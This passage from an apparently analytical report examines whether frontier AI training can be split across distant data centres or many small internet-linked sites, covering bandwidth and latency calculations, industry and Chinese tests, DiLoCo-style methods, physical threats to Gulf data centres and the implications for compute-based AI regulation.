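Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) that in March the Revolutionary Guards declared Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 US technology companies to be legitimate targets. The companies include Oracle and Cisco, two of the campus's partners. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, whose location had not been public, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with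 the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

Work on the campus continued through the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In June a speaker at a technology forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Humain's October customers partly support that claim, but the only one whose requested capacity has been published wants 50 MW, not a gigawatt.

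The UAE is nevertheless changing its plans. It had intended to put all 5 GW on one 26-square-kilometre site, but four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

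Putting chips underground would still leave the outdoor cooling equipment exposed, and Brookings notes that losing cooling, transformers or generators can stop a large site. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with some added protection. Spreading out the other four would limit the damage from any one strike, but a developer would have to link the sites to use all four for a single training run.

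## Can one training run be split between distant data centres?

A developer can split one training run between data centres a thousand kilometres apart with little loss of speed, if fast dedicated fibre connects them. Nvidia has done it with 3,072 chips at two sites, which together trained at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI calculates that 23 sites with a total of 10 GW could train a far larger model with similarly little slowdown. But the largest runs that companies have described used sites that were close together or an undisclosed distance apart.

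### How the sites share the work

The usual method is data parallelism. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, and the copies start out identical. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The developer divides a batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates how every parameter should change. The result is an update, a list with one number per parameter. (Researchers call it a gradient.)
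3. The sites combine their updates into one.
4. Every site applies the combined update, so the copies all change in the same way and stay identical.

Apart from small rounding differences, the model ends up the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

Only the third part needs heavy traffic between sites. In Epoch AI's design, fibre joins the sites in a ring. Each site splits its update into as many pieces as there are sites, and a different site collects the total for each piece. Adding starts on the far side of the ring from the collecting site. Each site along the way adds its own version of the piece to the sum it receives and passes the result on. The collecting site adds up the sums that arrive from both directions and sends the total back the same way.

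All the pieces move at the same time. By the end, each link has carried roughly one full update in each direction, and adding more sites barely changes that amount.

Thousands of chips also share the work inside each site. Nvidia's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes how to keep their traffic off the long links between sites. The chips at each site first combine their results, the sites then exchange only those totals, and each site distributes the final total to its own chips.

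Some other ways to divide a model don't suit long distances. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between chips, which have to exchange results many times within one step, so developers keep it inside a site. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model at different sites. Each site runs its layers and passes the intermediate results on, which also works over long links.

### Batch size, latency and bandwidth

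The sites exchange updates once per batch, so larger batches mean fewer exchanges. Adding text to a batch also makes its update more accurate, but only up to a point that researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond it, extra text barely improves the update, and most of the extra computing is wasted.

Bergsma and colleagues (2025) found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolated this to a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word) and estimated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, used at most 63 million tokens per batch.

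The time an exchange takes depends on latency, which is how long a signal takes to arrive, and bandwidth, which is how much data a link can carry per second. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of ordinary fibre, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km. A company can buy more bandwidth by adding fibres, but that doesn't make the light travel faster. To cut latency much, it has to move the sites closer together or use hollow-core fibre, in which light travels faster.

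The public internet is unsuitable mainly because it has too little bandwidth. Over a fast business connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending a single update for the model in Epoch AI's design would take about 32 hours, and the training run needs 1.8 million updates. Some newer methods exchange updates much less often, but Epoch AI's design doesn't use them.

### A 10 GW run beside 23 gas plants

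Epoch AI chose 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. It imagined a data centre beside each plant, with 4,800 km of fibre connecting the sites. Neighbouring sites would be about 210 km apart on average. Together, the sites would hold the 3.7 million chips from the worked example at the start of the report.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion parameters. The run lasts 100 days and consists entirely of pretraining, which Epoch AI chose as the hardest case.

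The first step is to find out how often the sites have to exchange updates:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take no more than about 5% of a step, or roughly 250 milliseconds. It assumed that each number in the update takes up 16 bits and that each link carries 6 petabits per second (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) in each direction:

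72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 192 milliseconds

4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

192 + 24 = 216 milliseconds, or roughly 220

The switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total. Over 1.8 million steps, the exchanges take about four and a half days. They should delay training by less than that, because a site can start sending the first parts of its update while its chips are still calculating the rest.

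Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. A link that fast is still affordable because the fibres it needs fit in one standard cable. Each pair of fibres can carry 64 wavelengths of light at 800 gigabits per second each, so about 120 pairs are enough.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the cable | 4,800 km × $53,000 | about $256 million |
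| Fibre and casing | 4,800 km × $6,700 | about $32 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × 240 × about $21,600 | about $120 million |
| **Network in total** | | **about $410 million** |
| Data centres, without chips | 10 GW × $9 billion | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | 51,000 × $3 million | about $150 billion |

The network accounts for less than 0.2% of the total cost. Even if it cost ten times as much, it would add less than 2%, so errors in the price of fibre would barely change the total.

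### Is there really 10 GW to spare?

The power supply is the weakest part of the design. The 23 plants have 10,031 MW to spare between them, barely more than the design needs. That figure is their unused capacity averaged over 2024, but a data centre needs power at every hour. When local demand peaks, other users on the grid would need the same electricity.

Epoch AI accepts that these particular plants are unlikely to have that much power ready for data centres, and uses them as a rough guide to how much power is available nearby. The list also has fewer separate locations than plants. Their coordinates put two of the plants in Georgia a few hundred metres apart, and two in New Jersey about a kilometre apart, so each pair may depend on the same power lines and gas pipelines.

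The design can cope with some of this. If a site has to cut its power use on a hot afternoon, the developer can give it a smaller share of each batch so the other sites don't have to wait. If plans for one plant fall through, the developer could use another somewhere else, because a few more sites or a few hundred more kilometres of cable would cost little and add only a millisecond or two of delay.

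### Larger models and smaller batches

The calculation is more sensitive to batch size. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, and keeps the 100 days of computing fixed. The slowdown assumes the chips wait during every exchange.

| Assumption | Computing per step | Exchange | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Signals take twice as long | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
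| Twice the parameters, same number in use per token | 4.8 s | 0.41 s | 9% |
| Half the batch size | 2.4 s | 0.22 s | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3's batch size | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3's batch size, twice the bandwidth | 0.27 s | 0.12 s | 44% |

Doubling the bandwidth would cost only about $150 million, because the extra fibres and switches could go along the same route. That would be enough to fix the problems in the third and fourth rows. However, the hardware limits how far bandwidth can be increased. The racks at the smallest site have a combined network capacity of about 44 petabits per second, and two links at double bandwidth would already use more than half of it.

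More bandwidth can't solve the problem with very small batches. Even if the data took no time to send, the 24 milliseconds of latency would take up 9% of each step.

A 10 GW run probably wouldn't need batches that small. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the square-root rule to scale its batch size to a run of 2,000 trillion tokens gives about 730 million tokens per batch, two-thirds of Epoch AI's figure, and a slowdown of about 7%. But no published training run comes close to 2,000 trillion tokens, so both estimates depend on the rule holding far beyond the data behind it.

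### What happens when a site or cable fails

A network of 23 sites has more parts that can fail. If each site were down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-day run would have more than two days in total with at least one site down. Microsoft says the grid supply at its Fairwater Atlanta site can be available 99.99% of the time. If all 23 sites were that reliable, the time with at least one site down would be under six hours.

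If a site failed, the run could continue without it, because the other sites have complete copies of the model and even the largest site does only about 8% of the work. The developer could send the failed site the current version of the model when it came back online. A single cut in the cable would turn the ring into a line, which still connects every site, but a second cut could split the network in two. The software has to detect these failures and adjust within seconds, and Epoch AI considers the extra engineering a real disadvantage of spreading out a run. It expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it.

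Damaged data is a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that each exchange would need about one retransmission, which would take about a millisecond.

### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia

Nvidia's 2025 test gives the best public evidence that one training run can be split between distant data centres. Nvidia first trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago. It then moved half the work to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, so each site had 1,536 chips. Together, the two sites processed text at over 96% of the rate in Chicago alone. The chips did useful arithmetic at 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% before the split.

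The sites split their updates into chunks and sent each chunk while the chips were doing other work. Epoch AI's calculation doesn't assume any such overlap, so it is conservative in this respect.

It may underestimate latency, though. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 km of straight fibre would take. The cable probably followed a longer route, or equipment along the way added delay. If the same happened in Epoch AI's ring, the slowdown would rise from 4.5% to 5%, as in the second row of the table.

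The test involved far less data than Epoch AI's design. An update for 340 billion parameters is about 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, roughly 1/200 the size of an update for the 72-trillion-parameter model. The design also has 1,200 times as many chips and 23 sites instead of two. The test therefore shows that a developer can handle the latency between two distant cities, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer can meet the bandwidth needs or coordinate dozens of sites.

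### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google was training across several sites by 2023. Lockwood cites Google's paper on the first Gemini model and a statement by Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business. Google grouped its TPU chips into units of 4,096, each holding a copy of the model, and used data parallelism across the units, both within and between data centres. Google hasn't published the distances. For the later Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI believes Google used two to four neighbouring buildings with 20–200 MW in total, perhaps all on its campus at New Albany, Ohio.

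Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre, or more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. These figures describe the network's capacity, not the size of an actual training run. The company also says it builds where power is available and combines sites to get past the limits of any one of them.

According to Lockwood, OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. An OpenAI paper on power also mentions training jobs that take up most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid".

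Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is a recent example of neighbouring buildings working together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the infrastructure behind Meta's new Muse models. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) says the cluster covers several buildings in one region and gives an example in which five share a network. A further layer of switches is meant to connect whole regions, with a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. That is about three to eight times the 6 petabits per second that Epoch AI assumed, so Epoch AI's figure looks technically realistic. Meta doesn't say how far apart the regions would be.

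The links between buildings are the bottleneck. The network inside a building typically has about 4.5 times the capacity of its connection to the layer above. Meta uses switches with more memory for the long cables, because more data is in transit at any moment and the switches have to store it if the receiving end falls behind.

Microsoft has gone furthest in designing for long distances. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that dedicated fibre connects them, that other sites will join later, and that several sites can support one training job. Microsoft built so far from Wisconsin to get land and power.

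Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports over 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year. If that figure counts each strand in a cable separately, as network companies usually do, Epoch AI's ring would need about six times as much. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, says the network's bandwidth is up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that were available between two sites, sending an update for a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough. Sending an update for Epoch AI's model would take nearly three seconds, more than half the duration of a training step.

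Neither of Microsoft's accounts names a model that trained in both places. In late 2025, Mark Russinovich, Microsoft's chief technology officer for cloud computing, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody else had reached the necessary scale.

Equipment makers expect demand for links between data centres to grow. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. Smaller firms also sell such links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link between two data centres 83 km apart that carries 136 terabits per second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds.

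### China's 40-city network and the 98% claim

China opened a national test network, the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), in December 2025. It has over 55,000 km of fibre and covers 40 cities. Its director, Liu Yunjie, said computing centres joined by the network are 98% as efficient as a single centre, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025).

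The figure probably comes from a very small test. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on training across regions (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025), describes an experiment with 24 Nvidia H20 chips. The researchers trained a 101-billion-parameter model first in one cluster, then across two clusters connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre. They used pipeline parallelism, so the long link carried intermediate results instead of full updates.

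| Test | Step at one site | Step at two sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 30 samples | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| Batch of 30, sending data during computing | 60.7 s | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| Batch of 128 samples | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The 98% result needed the largest batch, and each step took more than three minutes because there were only 24 chips. In Epoch AI's design, a step takes less than five seconds, so adding the same four-second delay to each step would nearly double the length of the run.

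The experiment is more useful for showing how sharing a network affects training. When the researchers added other traffic to the link, throughput fell by 60%. After they reserved capacity for the training data, the same traffic reduced throughput by less than 3%. This result supports the American companies' decision to use dedicated fibre.

The network's opening demonstration was also modest by the standards of AI training. Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025) reports that it moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in about 1.6 hours. That works out at 100 gigabits per second, a sixty-thousandth of the bandwidth of one link in Epoch AI's ring. Liu also said, as quoted in China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), that a model with around 100 billion parameters needs over 500,000 training steps, each of which would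 take about 16 seconds on the network. At that rate a run would last about 93 days, though he gave no example of a completed run.

Purple Mountain Laboratories intends its system to let ordinary companies adapt existing models on a few dozen chips at a time, using capacity now spread across many places and owners. It doesn't present the system as a way to train the largest models. It says developers of those models use at most three sites, located near each other and equipped with the same chips. The system could help with China's chip shortage by putting idle chips to work, but it wouldn't increase the total number of chips.

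China Telecom has run larger tests over shorter distances. One test used 1,024 chips to train a model with 177 billion parameters over a 500 km fibre loop between sites in Tianjin and Beijing, and achieved 97–99% of single-site performance (Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*). The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, 1/32 of the network capacity on the computing side.

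*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3% loss with 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 km apart. The paper calls the setup the first production deployment of training across data centres, although Google had described multi-site training for Gemini by 2023.

| Operator | Sites and distance | Size | Status |
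|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first Gemini | Several sites, distance unpublished | Groups of 4,096 chips | Production |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Probably 2–4 neighbouring buildings | 20–200 MW (estimate) | Production |
| Meta, Prometheus | Several buildings in one region | 676 MW of IT power | Production |
| Lei and colleagues | 2 sites, 120 km | 1,024 chips | Described as production |
| China Telecom | 2 sites, 500 km of fibre | 1,024 chips | Pilot |
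| Nvidia | 2 sites, 1,000 km | 3,072 chips | Test |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | 2 sites so far, 1,100 km | Hundreds of thousands of chips (design) | Network in use, no model named |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 2 sites, over 2,000 km | 24 chips | Test |

Developers have therefore shown that they can train large models across neighbouring buildings, and that smaller runs work over 1,000 km. Training a large model over that distance looks like a matter of engineering and money. Companies that already lay petabit links and spend tens of billions of dollars on chips should be able to manage it, at least with a handful of sites, though using 23 sites would be a much bigger step.

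### Which work is easier to spread

Pretraining is only part of the work. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a real 10 GW cluster to go to reinforcement learning rollouts, which are a model's attempts at tasks, and to synthetic data, which is text that models write for later training. Both are easy to split between sites because each attempt or document is a separate job.

In reinforcement learning, one site can train the model while others produce rollouts, which are the model's attempts at tasks. The training site periodically sends the other sites an updated copy of the model, and they send back the text of the attempts and the scores. The attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, but training can tolerate some delay.

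Pretraining with data parallelism requires far more traffic than sending finished attempts and an hourly copy of the model. Sending a trillion-parameter model over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds, so one new copy an hour would use about 2% of the link's capacity. A billion tokens of finished attempts come to about 4 gigabytes, which takes a third of a second to send. Pretraining with data parallelism would need 160 seconds on the same link for every step.

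Experiments use far more computing than final training runs, and they are easier still to spread across sites, because most fit inside one site and need no link to the others. A developer with several medium-sized campuses could therefore keep them all busy without splitting a pretraining run. It would need fast fibre between them only when a pretraining run became too large for its biggest site.

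## Can training work over slow links between many small sites?

Training over slow links works, but so far only for models much smaller than the leading ones. Developers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections by having each site train alone for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. That run used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4. The groups that train this way have far too few chips to train a leading model, which now looks like a bigger obstacle than slow connections.

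### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary data parallelism makes the sites exchange updates at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that needs an exchange only once every few hundred steps. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
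2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, using a standard training method. The copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives one number per parameter.
4. The sites average these lists of changes.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the result.

The last two steps are the outer update. With M sites, it is:

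Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ₁) + (θ_old − θ₂) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θ₁ to θ_M are the sites' models at the end of it, and η sets the size of the outer step. The term v, called momentum, carries over part of the earlier rounds' changes, and μ (often 0.9) sets how much. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this averaging worked much worse.

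In a test on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight sites and 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computing. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Waiting longer between exchanges reduces quality somewhat, and perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps than with 50. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this to drift between the copies of the model, which makes their average change a less accurate estimate of the change a tightly synchronised run would have made.

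### Smaller exchanges and larger models

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the sites still exchange the whole model each time, and the chips wait for the exchange to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the sites send the model in fragments, one after another, and keep training while a fragment is in transit. They also shorten each number they send to 4 bits.

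In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens, this cut the data exchanged from 441 terabytes to 1.1, with almost no change in quality. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take an estimated 53 minutes instead of four and a half days.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, examined how DiLoCo's quality changes with the size of the model and the number of sites. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compared the final loss, another measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary training:

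| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Larger models lose less performance when trained with DiLoCo, and with two sites, a model with 2.4 billion parameters did slightly better than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues predicted that this trend would continue, and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed it.

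More sites make the result worse, however, and even a 1% difference in loss takes a lot of computing to make up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. At that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single site, though this extrapolates far beyond anything tested.

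In both versions of DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends fragments to a central program. After a short grace period, the program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last exchange.

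Google tested this on a 5-billion-parameter model, with simulated failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips. The chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% in ordinary training, and the models scored about the same. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters.

In another Google test, extra chips joined and left the run in a simulated day-night cycle, with four times as many groups at the peak. Training took 38% less time than without the extra chips, for the same total computing. A developer could use the same approach to run some sites only when the local grid has spare electricity.

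*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) and *LACCO* (2026) propose ways to reduce the time chips spend waiting for an exchange.

### How much traffic this saves

Take a model with 72 billion parameters and a site that needs 40 seconds per step. These figures match Covenant-72B, the largest completed run over the internet. At 16 bits per parameter:

72 billion × 16 bits = 144 gigabytes per update

86,400 seconds per day ÷ 40 seconds = 2,160 steps per day

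2,160 × 144 gigabytes ≈ 311 terabytes per day

| Exchange | Data sent per site per day | Average speed needed | Data per day at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 311 TB | 29 gigabits per second | 78 TB |
| Every 100 steps | 3.1 TB | 288 megabits per second | 0.78 TB |
| Every 500 steps | 0.62 TB | 58 megabits per second | 0.16 TB |

The table counts one copy of each update. Combining updates in a ring roughly doubles the traffic but leaves the ratios unchanged.

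Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second, which would be just enough for an exchange every 500 steps. But the site in this example has eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few homes have. A site with ten times as many chips might finish each step in a tenth of the time, and would then need ten times the bandwidth.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares training runs over the internet with two centralised ones. Most of the FLOP figures are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

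| Run | Parameters | Participants or chips | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, internet | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, 112 chips | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, internet | 40 billion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, internet | 72 billion | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, internet | 8.6 billion | 330 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B, internet | 100 billion | 48 chips, stopped after two days | 7 × 10²⁰ |
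| Marin, one cluster | 535 billion, 23 billion per token | 792 chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (planned) |
| Grok 4, centralised | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor, and a validator program checked whether each participant's update improved the model. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps. They made each update about 146 times smaller by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at 2 bits each, and saving the remainder for later rounds.

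Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This was a large improvement over INTELLECT-1, which scored 32.7%, and Consilience, which scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would give. Covenant-72B also scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 65.6%, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B may owe part of its score to better training data.

Its reported speed is hard to reconcile with its reported bandwidth. Lidin and colleagues say the chips waited only 70 seconds in each round, with connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take over two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other sites would take about ten. The figures make more sense if each of a site's eight chips had that much bandwidth to itself.

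Covenant's method also requires every site to hold the whole model, so its participants needed at least eight B200 chips each. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each participant only some of the layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards, and compressed the data passing between layers about a hundredfold. The run lasted 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a central cluster, although participants joined 669 times and left 607 times.

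Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an attempt to train a larger model, split across single chips in five US data centres. The model trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable central cluster. But it processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total, so the run shows that the system works but provides little evidence of how good a finished model would be.

Cruz also argues that the approach is economical, because 16 older A100 chips rent for about $20 an hour, compared with about $50 for Covenant's eight B200s. But the B200s do roughly 3.6 times as much arithmetic, so they cost less for the same work.

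All these runs are small, as a comparison with Marin shows. Marin's developers planned to use more than five times Covenant's computing on only 11 racks of Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Those racks need about 2.2 MW of facility power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as an open science project that relies on donated computing.

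### Why Epoch AI doubts that such runs will catch up

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest centralised runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI believes that bandwidth won't prevent training across many small sites. INTELLECT-1 reduced its traffic using only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Stronger compression would let the same connections support a model eight times as large, trained with about 64 times as much computing because larger models also need more training data. Streaming could increase the computing by another factor of four. Together, these steps would bring INTELLECT-1's approach to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 3% of the computing used to train Grok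 4. Reaching frontier scale this way therefore depends on further improvements, though Covenant has already compressed its updates much more than Epoch AI assumed.

Chips are the harder problem. Covenant's published settings imply that its 17 or so active sites together performed about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about 800 times that speed to finish in 100 days:

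5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

800 × 17 sites ≈ 13,600 sites, or 109,000 B200 chips

Renting the sites at $50 each per hour would cost about $1.6 billion. Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that training across so many sites would also take six times as much computing, which would raise the bill to nearly $10 billion. A company with that much money could build a more efficient data centre of its own.

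Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much computing a network of volunteers or investors might gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total is generous because it assumes training could use the network's full speed. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines can't train AI models, but the same investment in AI chips would pay for a site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

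From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that training networks that run over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

That forecast could prove wrong if participants expect to make money. Bitcoin grew so large because its participants expected to profit, and Pluralis, the company behind Agora, wants to offer a similar incentive. No participant in its system holds the complete model, so the group could in principle charge for access and share the income. Owners of large data centres could also contribute idle chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100e when Epoch AI wrote, and 2% of that would have matched the largest single site.

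Unless someone has completed a much larger run without publishing it, growth in 2026 has been far below 20-fold. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience, and the later internet runs in the table used less. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the network that had trained Covenant. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a model released from that network since then, has 10 billion parameters.

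Reinforcement learning may suit these networks better. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers to generate rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating them took four times as much computing as the training itself. But its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

### One owner or many

The same methods can serve very different organisations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed training" for one organisation coordinating several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" for computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator.

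Whether the sites have one owner or many matters most when a government wants to inspect or stop a run. The government can approach a single company, however many sites that company has. If there are many owners, stopping some of them may only slow the run, because the others can carry on and new participants can join.

No project had fully removed central control when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and the 2026 runs still had weak points. Covenant's sites exchanged updates through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. A single program admitted participants to Pluralis-8B. A government could have disrupted either run without finding all the computers.

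### Do these methods undermine rules based on computing?

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These rules are easier to enforce when large training runs happen at a few large sites.

Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Providers could look for regular exchanges between the parts, but low-communication training makes these rare. INTELLECT-1's sites, for example, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. A developer could also vary the timing to hide the pattern. They also fear that a model running on many people's computers would have no off switch.

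Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, consider such fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Heim and Pilz add that secret sites would need large fibre projects, which are easy to notice.

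The argument about fibre is weak against DiLoCo, since an exchange every 500 steps can fit through an ordinary connection. The argument about ownership is much stronger, because these methods reduce communication but not the number of chips needed, which they can even increase. Kryś and colleagues accept this and expect export controls on chips to remain useful. For the same reason, a hidden programme of small sites would still have to obtain its chips without anyone noticing.

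Training across many small sites is a bigger challenge for rules with low compute thresholds than for rules aimed only at the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could pass that threshold in about 50 days at full speed. EU regulators may therefore face a model above the threshold with hundreds of owners well before any such network can compete with the largest companies.

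## When is one large site better than a linked network?

One large site is better for a developer that can power it without a long wait, or that cares most about keeping its model secret. A developer that fears an attack, or can't get enough power in one place in time, should prefer a linked network. Companies can still find a few gigawatts in one place, but a national project that pooled most of America's AI chips probably couldn't power them all at one site.

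### The same 5 GW, built two ways

A developer that wants 5 GW of facility power for one training run can build a single campus, or ten 500 MW sites in different regions joined by dedicated fibre. Either design would hold about 4.65 million H100e and cost around $150 billion, and the fibre would add well under 1% to that.

| | One 5 GW campus | Ten 500 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4.65 million H100e | 465,000 H100e at each |
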